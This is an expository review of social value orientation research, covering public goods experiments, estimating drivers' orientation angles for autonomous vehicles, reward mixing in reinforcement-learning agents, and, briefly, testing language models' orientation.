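- Beliefs about what others would do mattered much more than beliefs about what others wanted. Once Ackermann and Murphy knew how much someone expected others to contribute, knowing what orientation that person attributed to them added little.
- People contributed about as much in the single-round game as in the first round of the repeated game. They don't seem to have been cooperating early on to encourage their partners.
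- The orientation test and the strategy method gave related but different results, so someone's weights on payoffs don't fully determine how they respond to others' contributions.
- People behaved quite differently in the repeated game from how they had said they would in the strategy method.

The last finding is a problem for any attempt to sort people into conditional cooperators and free riders with a questionnaire. Saying what you would do if the others gave 5 points is evidently different from deciding what to do after seeing them give it.

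Participants' orientations also changed somewhat in response to their partners' behavior, as Ackermann had reported in his thesis. So preferences and beliefs aren't entirely separate causes of cooperation, because a disappointing round can lower both what you expect from your partners and how much you care about their payoffs.

The relative importance of orientation and beliefs can also depend on how experimenters describe the game. Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, again found that both predicted contributions. Different descriptions strengthened or weakened these relationships, but had mixed effects on how much people contributed.

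### Reciprocity as a separate difference between people

Conditional cooperators might respond to other people's behaviour because it changes how much they want to benefit those people. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in a setting where participants had nothing to predict. They first asked 148 people to choose one of the Slider's four basic payoff pairs for dividing money with a stranger: 85/15 (competitive), 100/50 (individualistic), 85/85 (prosocial) or 50/100 (altruistic). Of them, 73.6% chose the equal split.

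A different group of 148 people then took the Slider five times. The first time, they knew nothing about the other person. After that, they divided money with four people from the first group, each of whom had chosen a different option. They knew what each person had chosen and that the person hadn't expected anyone to see it, so a generous choice couldn't have been an attempt to win a favour.

| The other person | Average Slider score |
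|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° |
| Had made the competitive choice | 12.4° |
| Had made the individualistic choice | 17.7° |
| Had made the prosocial choice | 28.7° |
| Had made the altruistic choice | 28.5° |

People were less generous to those who had been mean and more generous to those who had been kind. They couldn't gain anything by this, because there was no later round. A fixed weight on the other's payoff can't produce this pattern, even with accurate expectations.

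A dislike of inequality might explain some of it. Participants knew that they would receive money from one of these four people's choices as well as from their own. Someone facing the competitive person might have given less only because that person had already kept 85 and left them 15. But the altruistic person had kept only 50 and given away 100. Anyone who wanted to even out the totals should have given this person more than the one who had chosen 85 each, and on average participants didn't. So they were probably also reacting to what the choices revealed about the other person.

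People varied a lot in how much they reacted. About 10% had the same score towards everyone. One individualistic participant treated all four people as selfishly as they treated a stranger, while another was selfish towards the two selfish people and generous towards the two kind ones. A few reactions were hard to explain, such as becoming more generous towards everyone, whatever they had done.

People's first Slider scores were unrelated to how much they reacted overall. Ackermann and colleagues therefore treat reciprocity as an individual difference separate from orientation towards strangers. By contrast, in the earlier studies they cite, prosocial people seemed more likely to reciprocate.

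The direction of the reaction did depend on the first score. People with high scores mostly became less generous towards selfish people, while people with low scores mostly became more generous towards kind ones. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because someone who scored unusually high by chance the first time will tend to score lower afterwards, which looks like a negative reaction. Prosocial people also had less room to become more generous towards a prosocial person, because they were already generous to strangers.

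These results suggest another reason why proself people cooperate more when they expect cooperation. Someone who gives little weight to strangers' outcomes may give considerably more to a known cooperator's, and merely expecting cooperation might have a similar effect. A standard test can't detect this because it measures how people treat someone they know nothing about. Researchers have to repeat the test with a partner whose behaviour the person already knows to find out whether someone who answers selfishly is selfish towards everyone or would respond generously to kindness.

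## Estimating a driver's orientation from how they drive

A psychologist can find out how someone treats a kind or hostile partner by describing that partner and repeating the test. Drivers who need somebody to let them in have to make a similar judgement about strangers without a test, often within seconds. Some autonomous vehicle engineers have tried to automate this judgement by estimating a driver's weight angle from how the car moves.

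*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) treats driving as a series of social dilemmas. A driver who brakes so that someone else can merge loses a little time and comfort, while the other driver may gain a lot. If nobody did this, congestion would get worse and drivers as a group would lose out. An autonomous car that could tell which drivers will make room could merge or turn when they do, instead of waiting for an empty road.

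### From recorded traffic to an angle

The formula is again cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other's reward. The experimenter sets the payoffs in a decomposed game, but driving has no preset payoffs, so Schwarting and his co-authors first had to estimate what drivers want.

They did this with recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 from a public dataset called NGSIM. The team's patent application, *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), lists factors that can count towards a driver's reward: progress along the road, comfort, keeping to a desired speed, not tailgating, avoiding collisions and staying in the middle of the lane. Each factor has a weight, which a technique called inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour. The technique assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so a path with one more point of utility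 is about 2.7 times as likely. It then searches for the weights that make the recorded paths as probable as possible.

Once it has the rewards, the autonomous car can estimate a driver's angle. It predicts the path a driver would follow at each of a range of candidate angles and compares these paths with what the driver actually did. The closer the match, the more likely the angle. Suppose the predicted position is 6 metres from the driver's actual position for an individualist (0°) and 1 metre from it for a driver at 45°. If likelihood falls off with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, 45° is about seven times as likely as 0°.

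This only works when drivers with different angles would behave differently. If two cars are too far apart to affect each other, an altruist and a competitor might follow the same path, so watching them reveals nothing about their angles. The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated driver whose angle was 80°. The estimate was poor until the autonomous car neared the end of its lane and the two cars had to respond to each other. It then quickly converged on the right value, but drifted away again after the merge, although the simulated driver's angle had not changed.

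Each driver's best path also depends on what the others do. At a four-way stop, the order of arrival decides who leads and who follows, but in most traffic nobody has a clear claim to go first. Schwarting and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of paths in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. One way to find it is to update each driver's path in turn, given the others' latest paths, until none of them changes, but this can be too slow for a moving car. The researchers instead solve the mathematical conditions for every driver's best path all at once.

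The autonomous car repeats the following cycle as it drives:

1. Observe the state of every car, such as its position and speed.
2. Update the estimated angle of every other driver.
3. Choose an angle for itself.
4. Solve the game, which gives a plan for itself and a prediction for everyone else.
5. Carry out the plan.

The car's own angle is a design choice, which its makers can fix or vary with the situation. The other drivers' angles are estimates.

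### A left turn across traffic

In one of the simulations, an autonomous car has to turn left across oncoming traffic with no signal to hold the other cars back. The first two oncoming drivers are individualists, whom the researchers call egoistic, and the car correctly predicts that they won't slow down. The third is an altruist who slows and lets a gap open, and the autonomous car turns through it.

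Anyone who knows how braking affects both drivers' payoffs can work out the oncoming driver's angle from their change in speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that when the oncoming driver slows by x metres per second, they lose x² points, because hard braking is much more unpleasant than gentle braking, and the turning driver gains 4x points. If the oncoming driver gives the other's payoff a weight of w, their utility is −x² + 4wx, which is highest when x = 2w. An individualist doesn't slow at all. A driver at 26.6°, with a w of 0.5, slows by 1 metre per second, and a driver at 45° slows by 2. A competitor at −45° speeds up by 2 to close the gap.

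Each extra bit of braking burdens the driver more than the last, so the driver's response changes smoothly with the angle. The Slider's options lie on straight lines, so a person with linear weights can get only a few scores. Motion could in principle give a much finer measurement than the Slider's six questions, as long as the observer estimates the gains and losses correctly.

### The test on 92 merges

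The researchers tested their predictions on 92 merges from the Highway 101 recordings, in which cars joined congested traffic from an on-ramp. The baseline method assumed that drivers plan their own best path and treat other cars as moving obstacles that will stay in their lanes. The other three methods used the game: one set every driver's angle to 0°, one used the best fixed angle for each interaction, and one repeatedly re-estimated the angles during the merge. The error is the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, relative to the baseline.

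| Method | Squared error | Reduction from baseline | Reduction from egoistic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 | | |
| Game, egoistic drivers | 0.947 | 5.3% | |
| Game, best fixed angle | 0.821 | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| Game, re-estimated angle | 0.753 | 24.7% | 20.5% |

The researchers' headline figure of a 25% improvement compares the last row with the first, so part of it comes from modelling interaction at all. The 20% improvement over the egoistic game is a better measure of what the angles add. Squaring the errors also makes the gains look larger than they would in metres. The square root of 0.753 is about 0.87, so the typical error in distance fell by about 13% from the baseline and about 11% from the egoistic game.

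About half of the total reduction comes from giving each interaction its own fixed angle, so something about each merge seems stable enough for a single number to capture. It could be the driver's character, the layout of the cars or the space available, which can't be distinguished from a number fitted to one merge.

An extra adjustable number usually improves a model's fit, whatever it represents. The re-estimated angle passes a harder test, because the researchers estimated it from motion they had already observed and used it to predict what came next. The results are good evidence that drivers differ in a way that helps predict their driving. But none of the four methods includes a different adjustable number, such as one for how cautious a driver is, so the results don't show that the difference lies in how drivers weigh other people's outcomes.

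### A change of heart or a change of circumstances?

In one merge, the driver in the main lane at first looks egoistic and doesn't leave enough room for the merging car. About three seconds later this driver drops back, and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car is in, the driver closes the gap and looks egoistic again.

This is hard to reconcile with the definition of social value orientation as a stable preference. (Paul Van Lange, who co-wrote that definition in 1997, edited the paper for the journal.) The driver's preference may really have changed. They might have noticed that the other driver was stuck, felt generous for a moment and then gone back to thinking about their own journey. Events in a public goods game can shift people's test scores, so a temporary change on the road is possible.

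But a driver with a fixed angle could make the same three moves. Suppose their w is always 0.5. At first, making room would lose them 3 points and gain the merging driver 4. They would give up at most 2 points for that, so they stay where they are. A few seconds later, the merging car is running out of lane, so a gap would gain its driver 8 points. Traffic has also slowed, so making room would now lose the first driver only 2. They would give up as many as 4, so they drop back. After the merge, the gap no longer helps anyone, so they close it.

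A model with the right gains and losses would estimate this driver's orientation at 26.6° throughout. If a model's estimate changes, the model may have the gains and losses wrong. The final return to egoism is especially weak evidence that the driver's preference changed, because the cars had largely finished interacting by then. The estimate for the simulated driver at 80° also drifted at that stage.

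Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than non-merging ones, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.002). The two groups are probably not different kinds of people, since everyone on an on-ramp has to merge and many of the drivers already on the highway must have done so a few minutes earlier. So either merging makes people want to get ahead of others, or the estimated angle partly reflects the situation merging drivers are in.

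### What else the angle can absorb

In the left-turn example, the observer worked out w from the rule x = 2w. That rule gives the wrong answer if the driver has motives that the observer has left out:

- A cautious individualist gains 2 points of safety for every metre per second they slow. They slow by 1 for their own sake, and the observer puts them at 26.6°.
- A driver with a w of 0.25 finds braking only half as unpleasant as the observer assumes. They also slow by 1, and the observer again puts them at 26.6°, although their angle is 14.0°.
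- A merging individualist loses an extra 4 points for every metre per second they slow, because their lane is about to end. They speed up by 2, and the observer puts them at −45° and concludes that they are competitive.

The method's rewards cover safety, comfort and progress, so it does consider these motives. But if every driver is given the same reward function, that function describes drivers on average, and an unusually cautious driver will tend to look unusually prosocial. The patent application covers versions in which the other vehicles all share one utility function, and versions in which the function depends on where a vehicle is on the road. Using location could help where a lane ends, but it wouldn't account for differences between people.

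The learned rewards might also already include some concern for others. Where drivers routinely make room for each other, an algorithm could record part of that courtesy as a personal preference for large gaps. The angle would then measure how a driver differs from the local norm, so a driver at 0° might care about others as much as most people do.

Where the cars start also affects who goes first. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), nine pairs of people drove towards a merge point in linked simulators, controlling only their acceleration. They would crash if both kept to their initial speed. The situation was symmetrical, so neither driver was joining the other's road. *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* reports that the cars' initial positions and speeds could still explain which driver merged first. Schwarting and colleagues' game also takes positions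 and speeds into account, but if it underestimates the advantage of being slightly ahead, the driver with that advantage will look selfish.

Traffic rules and customs create a similar problem. A driver who stops at a red light lets other people go first, but we can't infer from this how much the driver cares about them. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes driving as governed by both legal and social norms. In congested traffic, for example, the law forbids collisions but doesn't specify how drivers should make gaps for each other, so they rely on custom. Somebody who always lets in exactly one car may be following a custom about taking turns, and an oncoming driver who doesn't brake for a left-turning car may be using their right of way.

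Another difficulty is separating what drivers want from what they expect others to do. Messick and McClintock avoided this problem by removing the other player's move from their games, but estimating orientation from traffic brings it back. Even an individualist will brake to avoid a crash if another car starts to turn across their path, and one who merely expects the turn may brake early, just as an altruist would. Schwarting and colleagues write that a driver who maximised only their own reward would never brake for a turning car, but this holds only if the other car waits and the driver expects it to. The Nash equilibrium assumes that drivers anticipate each other correctly, so a driver's wrong guess can appear in the estimate as an unusual preference.

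For these reasons, the rapid swings in the estimates probably reflect changing circumstances more than changing preferences. The angle may still partly indicate how much a driver cares about others, but it isn't clear how well.

### Can better data separate the explanations?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine its value. If caution and concern for others produce exactly the same braking, no amount of braking data can distinguish them, so concern for others is not identifiable from braking alone.

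Observing a driver in different situations might distinguish caution from prosociality. A cautious driver will probably leave a long gap behind every car, while a prosocial driver will probably slow mainly when somebody would benefit. An autonomous car could therefore learn how cautious a driver is while nobody is trying to merge, then estimate the driver's social value orientation angle once somebody is.

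Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network*, estimate a driver's goals and orientation together. In their model, each driver has one of four orientations (altruistic, prosocial, egoistic or competitive) and a set of weights on three personal goals: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, getting there quickly, and avoiding the effort of changing speed or lane. The system starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of orientation and weights, then updates them with each new observation of the driver.

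An egoistic driver who cares only about avoiding effort would keep to the same speed and ignore a merging car, while a prosocial driver who also prefers to avoid effort might slow down or change lanes to help. But an egoistic driver who wants to keep a distance from the merging car might also slow down. If a movement is equally probable under two explanations, observing it doesn't change which one is more likely, so the system's answer still depends on its starting assumption. The system's advantage is that it can consider both explanations, while a method that estimates only the angle has to attribute all the slowing to concern for others.

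Li and colleagues report that their system predicts real traffic with good accuracy over short periods, but over longer periods they claim only that it predicts the general kind of behaviour. In tests with recorded traffic, the system merged safely and faster than the human drivers had.

### The case for prediction

Schwarting and colleagues could reply that an autonomous car needs to know that a driver will slow down, but not why. They assume that their model captures the result of people's decisions, not that people calculate utilities while driving. As support, they cite the model's success at predicting real merges.

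Better predictions could also make autonomous cars easier for other people to anticipate. In a 2018 analysis of California accidents involving autonomous vehicles, cited by the researchers, human drivers had run into the back of the autonomous car in 57% of crashes. Many of these happened because the car did something the human driver hadn't expected. Schwarting told MIT News that human-like behaviour is fundamental to safety because it lets people understand what a car is doing and respond appropriately. For this purpose, a single number that improves predictions is useful regardless of what it measures. The planner must still respect its safety constraints, whatever angles it estimates.

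This is a strong argument for using the angle to predict the next few seconds of the same encounter, but a weaker one when the circumstances change. Three drivers who slowed for different reasons could have the same estimated angle during the first encounter. The one who slowed out of caution will probably slow again for a car that pushes in, whether or not it needs the space. The one who slowed to help might not, and the one who slowed because it was their turn to give way may refuse to do so a second time.

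The difference matters for one use proposed in the patent application, in which a central server would calculate the characteristics of vehicles and share them with several autonomous cars nearby. Sharing would be useful if drivers who are prosocial towards one car are likely to be prosocial towards the next. But if the estimate mainly reflects the first car's position and speed, passing it on could make the second car's predictions worse.

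### Later versions

Researchers still disagree about whether the angle should change during an encounter. *SocialTraj* (2025), which predicts trajectories with a diffusion model, assumes that each driver's orientation stays the same during a short interaction. It cites evidence that people moving through crowds have consistent social preferences over short periods.

Rong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle*, let the angle vary over time. They feed it into a neural network along with the cars' past movements, and compare this with a network given only the movements. They conclude that including orientation makes the planned path more reliable "to a certain extent". They also observe that orientation helps less as the vehicles stop interacting, which fits the result for the simulated driver at 80°. The standard deviation for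 their model is 0.78 metres, compared with 2.07 to 4.56 metres for one alternative and 1.35 to 4.45 metres for another. Their algorithm also includes a new training goal, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from orientation.

A much simpler calculation appears in Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*. They call social value orientation a stable personality trait, but recalculate it from moment to moment as

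angle = arctan(distance the autonomous car moved / distance the other driver moved)

Both distances cover the same short period, so their ratio equals the ratio of the two cars' speeds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the other driver gets 45°, the angle of someone who maximises the sum of both outcomes, even if that driver hasn't noticed the autonomous car. If the other driver speeds up to 40 while the autonomous car stays at 30, the angle falls to 36.9°.

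The Ring Measure also calculates an angle from what each person ends up with, but its totals reflect a preference because everyone chooses from the same full circle of options. A driver's speed also depends on traffic, the speed limit and how much of a hurry they are in, and the formula leaves out the alternatives they turned down. Wang, Jin and their co-authors combine the angle with the cars' relative speed, acceleration and distance to judge whether the driver intends to yield. They report that their lane-changing system was safer and more efficient than existing ones in simulation. The angle may contribute to that result, but it is closer to a measure of relative speed than of how much someone cares about others.

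Engineers were still developing the idea in 2026, when *Drive with SVO* (2026) applied social value orientation to how autonomous vehicles make decisions.

### Comparing road estimates with test scores

No published study appears to have checked whether drivers who score as prosocial on a test of social value orientation also look prosocial on the road. The Highway 101 recordings can't be used to check this, because nobody tested the drivers. Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which about 50% of people were prosocial and about 40% individualistic as a reason to expect a model that includes orientations to do better than one that assumes drivers are purely selfish. But even if road estimates showed the same proportions, the same people might not be prosocial in both settings.

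Linked driving simulators would make the comparison possible. Researchers could give people the Slider a week or more before they drive, then have each person drive with several partners from controlled starting positions. They would need to compare people's rankings on the two measures, not the angles themselves, because Slider scores and weight angles are on different scales.

They would also need more than the 18 drivers in the merging experiment. With 18 drivers, an observed correlation of .30 would be compatible with a true value from about −.19 to .67. They would need about 85 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. If everyone drove both on the main road and on the ramp, the researchers could also find out whether the same drivers are estimated to be competitive in both positions, or whether the estimate depends on who is merging.

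## Giving artificial agents an orientation through their reward

An engineer building an autonomous car can give it an assigned orientation by choosing a weight angle and writing it into the car's objective. Another driver's angle has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong.

Designers usually give an artificial agent a social value orientation through reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In reward mixing, this number is cos(angle) × the agent's own reward + sin(angle) × the others' reward. The designer must also decide what counts as another person's reward and how to combine the rewards of several people, and these decisions can matter as much as the angle.

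### A car and a pedestrian

Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, trained a simulated car to drive along a straight road that one pedestrian might cross. The car's own reward includes 40 points for reaching its goal, −100 points for a collision and a smaller term that encourages it to hurry.

The pedestrian's reward is proportional to how fast they walk towards the other side, but it counts only while they are crossing in front of the car. It shrinks towards zero as the car gets close, so that the car doesn't learn to stop right beside them. A pedestrian who waits half a second and crosses behind the car adds nothing to the reward. The reward therefore measures whether the car gave way rather than how well the pedestrian's journey went, and some pedestrians might prefer the car to hurry past.

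The collision penalty is part of the car's own reward, so the formula multiplies it by cos(angle). The penalty is 100 points at 0° but only about 17 at 80°. At 90°, a fully altruistic car would have no direct penalty for hitting someone. Crosato and his co-authors stopped at 80° and report that changing the angle did not affect pedestrian safety, but a designer using larger angles should put the penalty outside the formula.

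In sample episodes, the car at 0° sped up to stop the pedestrian from crossing, while the car at 80° slowed early to let them start. The car at 40° also gave way, but drove in a style between the other two. An ordinary reward that covers only the vehicle's own goals produces the 0° car.

Assigning an agent an angle sets how it weighs others' rewards, but doesn't guarantee the matching behaviour. At first, training produced aggressive cars even at angles close to 90°. The simulated pedestrians were cautious, so the car had little chance to learn that braking could earn it the pedestrian's reward. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training.

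### Adding up several other drivers

*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) studies a harder case, in which a car must merge into a stream of four autonomous cars and 20 simulated human drivers. Each autonomous car's own reward depends on its distance travelled, speed and smoothness. A second angle divides the car's concern for others between autonomous cars and human drivers. The reward adds up the human drivers' utilities, such as their speeds, and gives distant drivers less weight.

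Adding up rewards makes the effect of the main angle depend on how many vehicles are nearby. Suppose both angles are 45° and distance doesn't matter. The car's own reward has a weight of 0.71 and each other vehicle's has a weight of 0.5. With eight others nearby, their combined weight is 4, nearly six times the car's own. If the designer instead averaged the eight rewards and used a single angle of 45°, each of them would have a weight of only 0.09. To maximise the total for all nine vehicles, the main angle in the first design would have to be 54.7°, and the single angle in the second would have to be 82.9°.

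The reward also includes a bonus for a successful merge. Toghi and colleagues say its effect is about ten times that of the other terms, so training mostly teaches the cars to let the merging vehicle in.

Human drivers on the ramp failed to merge in most episodes when the autonomous cars were purely egoistic or gave weight only to other autonomous cars. When the cars gave equal weight to human drivers and other autonomous cars, only 12.2% of merges failed. One car learned to slow down and change lanes to make a gap, while the others sped up to make room.

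| Cars that give weight to both groups | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no single car could make the merge possible. The table therefore shows how much coordination can help when it is necessary, but not how often it is necessary on real roads.

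### Which angle is best?

Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles and, for each angle, averaged the percentage of episodes with a crash and the percentage with a failed merge. The best angle, which had the lowest average, was between 0° and 90°. One likely reason is that a car at 90° gets no reward for its own progress or smooth driving, and such rewards help a car learn to drive at all.

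The answer depends on what the researchers chose to measure. In their simulator, a failed merge nearly always causes a crash, because the car can't stop on the ramp and hits a barrier at the end. The percentages of failed merges and crashes are therefore almost the same, so their relative importance hardly matters. Their relative importance could matter a lot on a road where drivers can stop and wait.

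The score also leaves out delays to the cars already on the highway. Toghi and colleagues checked this separately and found that human drivers and autonomous cars both travelled further on average when the autonomous cars gave weight to everyone than when they were egoistic. Slowing down for the merging car delayed only a limited number of vehicles behind it.

The best angle might also depend on the human drivers. The researchers gave each simulated driver an orientation taken from laboratory data and used it to set how polite the driver was when changing lanes. This assumes that how people divide money predicts how they drive, which has not been tested.

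### The same angle in different traffic

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) tested cars among aggressive, moderate and conservative simulated drivers. The aggressive drivers would follow half a second behind the car in front, while the conservative ones left three seconds.

Altruistic cars improved safety and efficiency more when the human drivers were more aggressive. Valiente and colleagues distinguish aggressiveness from egoism, since a selfish driver may drive cautiously to protect themselves. But their simulation varied the two together, because aggressive drivers had a politeness of 0 and conservative drivers had a politeness of 1. The altruistic cars may have helped more because the human drivers were selfish, because those drivers drove close together, or both.

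Cars trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. The researchers think these cars had learned to rely on human drivers to make room. Training with moderate or mixed drivers worked better. Cars with the same assigned angle can behave very differently, as can people with the same orientation but different expectations.

### Rewarding a ratio instead of a sum

Not every designer who assigns a social value orientation uses reward mixing. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target for how rewards should be distributed. They first calculate an angle from what everyone received:

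actual angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The agent then maximises

own reward − c × |target angle − actual angle|

where c sets how much it loses for each degree by which it misses the target.

With a target of 45°, there is no penalty when the others' average reward equals the agent's own. A 45° target therefore favors equality in this design, whereas a 45° angle in reward mixing with one other person favors the largest sum. In the earlier choice between 500 each and a split of 600 for the agent and 900 for the other, a reward-mixing agent at 45° takes the unequal split. An agent with a target of 45° would gain 100 points from that split but lose 11.3 × c, because the split's actual angle is 56.3°. It takes the equal split if c is above about 8.8.

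The two meanings are easy to confuse because, on Griesinger and Livingston's circle, the point with the largest sum is also the one where both people get the same positive amount.

The other angles also have different meanings:

| Angle | Reward mixing | Target ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Only the agent's own reward counts | Own reward counts, with a penalty when others receive anything |
| 45° | Both rewards count equally | Own reward counts, with a penalty for inequality in either direction |
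| 90° | Only the others' reward counts | Own reward counts, with a penalty unless others receive far more |

The target-ratio column assumes that rewards are positive. An agent with a target of 0° can gain by reducing the others' rewards even if its own stays the same, so it is slightly competitive. An agent with a target of 45° can gain in the same way when its own reward is lower than theirs. A reward-mixing agent at an angle between 0° and 90° never benefits from another's loss alone.

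### What uniform and mixed populations did

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in two games where agents collect apples, with five agents playing at a time. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for good. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too polluted, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river.

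Some populations were uniform, with every agent at the same angle (0°, 45° or 90°). Others were mixed, with angles spread around an average. The table shows each group's total reward and its equality score, from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
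| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform 45° population in HarvestPatch had almost perfect equality, but its group total was less than half that of the uniform 90° population. This is consistent with a reward that penalises inequality without directly rewarding a larger group total.

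The uniform 90° populations earned much more reward, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent aimed for the others to have more than itself, which they could not all achieve. Most agents supported the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples. Judging these populations only by their total reward would hide how unevenly it was shared.

McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median rewards, which a few agents with very high rewards can't raise. Mixed populations had a higher median than uniform ones in both HarvestPatch (27.8 versus 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 versus 4.2). They conclude that diversity helps agents learn behaviour that works in a wider range of groups.

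The evidence that diversity itself helped is weaker than it looks. The best mixed populations had an average angle of 75°, but no uniform population was set to 75°, so the average rather than the spread might explain their success. At 45°, where the two can be compared directly, mixed populations earned only slightly more in total, and in Cleanup their rewards were less equal. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a higher median when the average angle was high, but the corresponding result in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

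The effect of an individual agent's angle is clearer. Within one mixed population for each game, agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. They also went to clean before the orchard was empty. Overall, though, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their target angles implied.

### Does more concern always help?

A small game with reward mixing can also produce a high total that goes mostly to one agent. Suppose that agents A and B share a stock of something valuable. A takes a units, B takes b units, and each unit is worth 12 − a − b because taking more leaves the stock in worse condition. Each agent maximises its own payoff + w × the other's, where w is again tan(angle). A's best choice is then

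a = 6 − (1 + w) × b / 2

or zero if this is negative, and B's is the same with a and b exchanged. (Economists call this a quadratic game because the payoffs contain squares of the choices.) The table gives a Nash equilibrium for each of several pairs of angles.

| Angle of A | Angle of B | A takes | B takes | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 26.6° | 26.6° | 3.4 | 3.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
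| 26.6° | 0° | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 45° | 0° | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 63.4° | 63.4° | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 |

Raising both angles from 0° to 26.6° helps both agents, because each takes less. Raising only A's angle increases the total payoff but reduces A's, because B takes more when A takes less. When A's angle reaches 45°, A takes nothing.

With both agents at 45°, any split of 6 units is an equilibrium, because an agent that maximises the sum has no preference about who receives it. Above 45°, equal shares become unstable. At 63.4°, each agent taking 2.4 is an equilibrium, but if B takes slightly more, A cuts back by 1.5 times that amount, and B then takes even more. They end up at the result in the last row, or its mirror image. As in the uniform 90° populations, the total is high but one agent gets nearly everything.

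Concern for others can also benefit the agent that has it. Suppose the agents work on a shared project instead, and each unit of A's effort is worth 4 − a + b to A, with the equivalent formula for B. Two agents at 0° again get 16 each. If A's angle rises to 26.6°, A works harder, which gives B a selfish reason to work harder too. A's payoff rises to 17.9 and B's to 23.0. The same angle can therefore hurt or help the agent that has it, depending on whether the other agent responds to generosity by taking more or by contributing more.

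### Who should choose the angle?

In the game with the shared stock, a designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff has a reason to choose 0° over 26.6°. Their agent earns 23.0 instead of 17.6 if the other designer chooses 26.6°, and 16 instead of 11.5 if the other chooses 0°. But both agents earn more when both designers choose 26.6° than when both choose 0°, so choosing the angle is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A designer could do even better against an agent at 0° by choosing a competitive angle of −45°. Their agent would take 6 units and get 18, while the other would take 3 and get 9.

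Car manufacturers could face a similar problem. Passengers might prefer a road where every car makes room for others, but each might still buy the car that gets them home fastest. Toghi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every autonomous car the same angle. On real roads, cars from different manufacturers may have different angles, unless a regulator or an industry standard sets a minimum.

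Letting passengers choose the setting would respect their preferences, but not those of people outside the car. A passenger in a hurry might be happy with Crosato and colleagues' car at 0°, but the pedestrian it keeps on the pavement never agreed to that setting. Passengers might also accept a few seconds' delay for one merging driver but not want their car to let in everyone at a busy ramp, which it could do if its reward adds up the benefits to many drivers.

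### Can others exploit a car that gives way?

In the book chapter *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) warn that people could take advantage of overcautious autonomous cars. Such a car might slow down for another driver despite having the right of way. They also note that drivers stuck behind a car that keeps slowing down may become aggressive.

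Fixed weights do not prevent this. Suppose that letting a driver push in delays the autonomous car by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 4. If the car gives equal weight to its own time and the other driver's, it gives way every time, even to a driver who pushes in because they have learned that it always works. The formula does not distinguish this driver from one who really needs help.

The driving simulations can't show how serious the problem would be. Altruistic cars did well among aggressive drivers, but those drivers followed rules with fixed settings and couldn't learn that autonomous cars would give way. The measures of success also covered all traffic, so they could improve even if the cars that gave way did worse. A better test would let the other drivers learn too, and report the altruistic cars' delays separately.

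A designer could make the car give less weight to the outcomes of drivers who force their way in. But this would discourage those drivers only if they noticed the difference, and a car seldom meets the same driver twice. The car would also have to recognise when a driver was pushing in deliberately, which is difficult from a few seconds of movement.

Some exploitation doesn't depend on the car's orientation. Crosato and colleagues also tested their cars with pedestrians who crossed regardless of the car's speed and position. Anyone who knows that a car will avoid a collision can make it stop by stepping into the road. Lowering the angle can't prevent this, because even a car at 0° has to brake for a person in front of it.

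## Testing and steering language models with social value orientation

The cars and apple-collecting agents got their orientation from a formula in their reward. A language model, a program that continues a piece of text one word or word fragment at a time, can get one from a description in its prompt, the text it continues. Researchers study this induced orientation by seeing how the description changes the model's choices. They can also leave the description out, ask the model the questions they would ask a person, and score its answers, which gives an elicited orientation.

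Eliciting a model's social value orientation shows how it divides points when nobody has told it whom to favour. Inducing an orientation tests whether the model can work out how someone with particular preferences would act, which it could do well without having stable preferences of its own.

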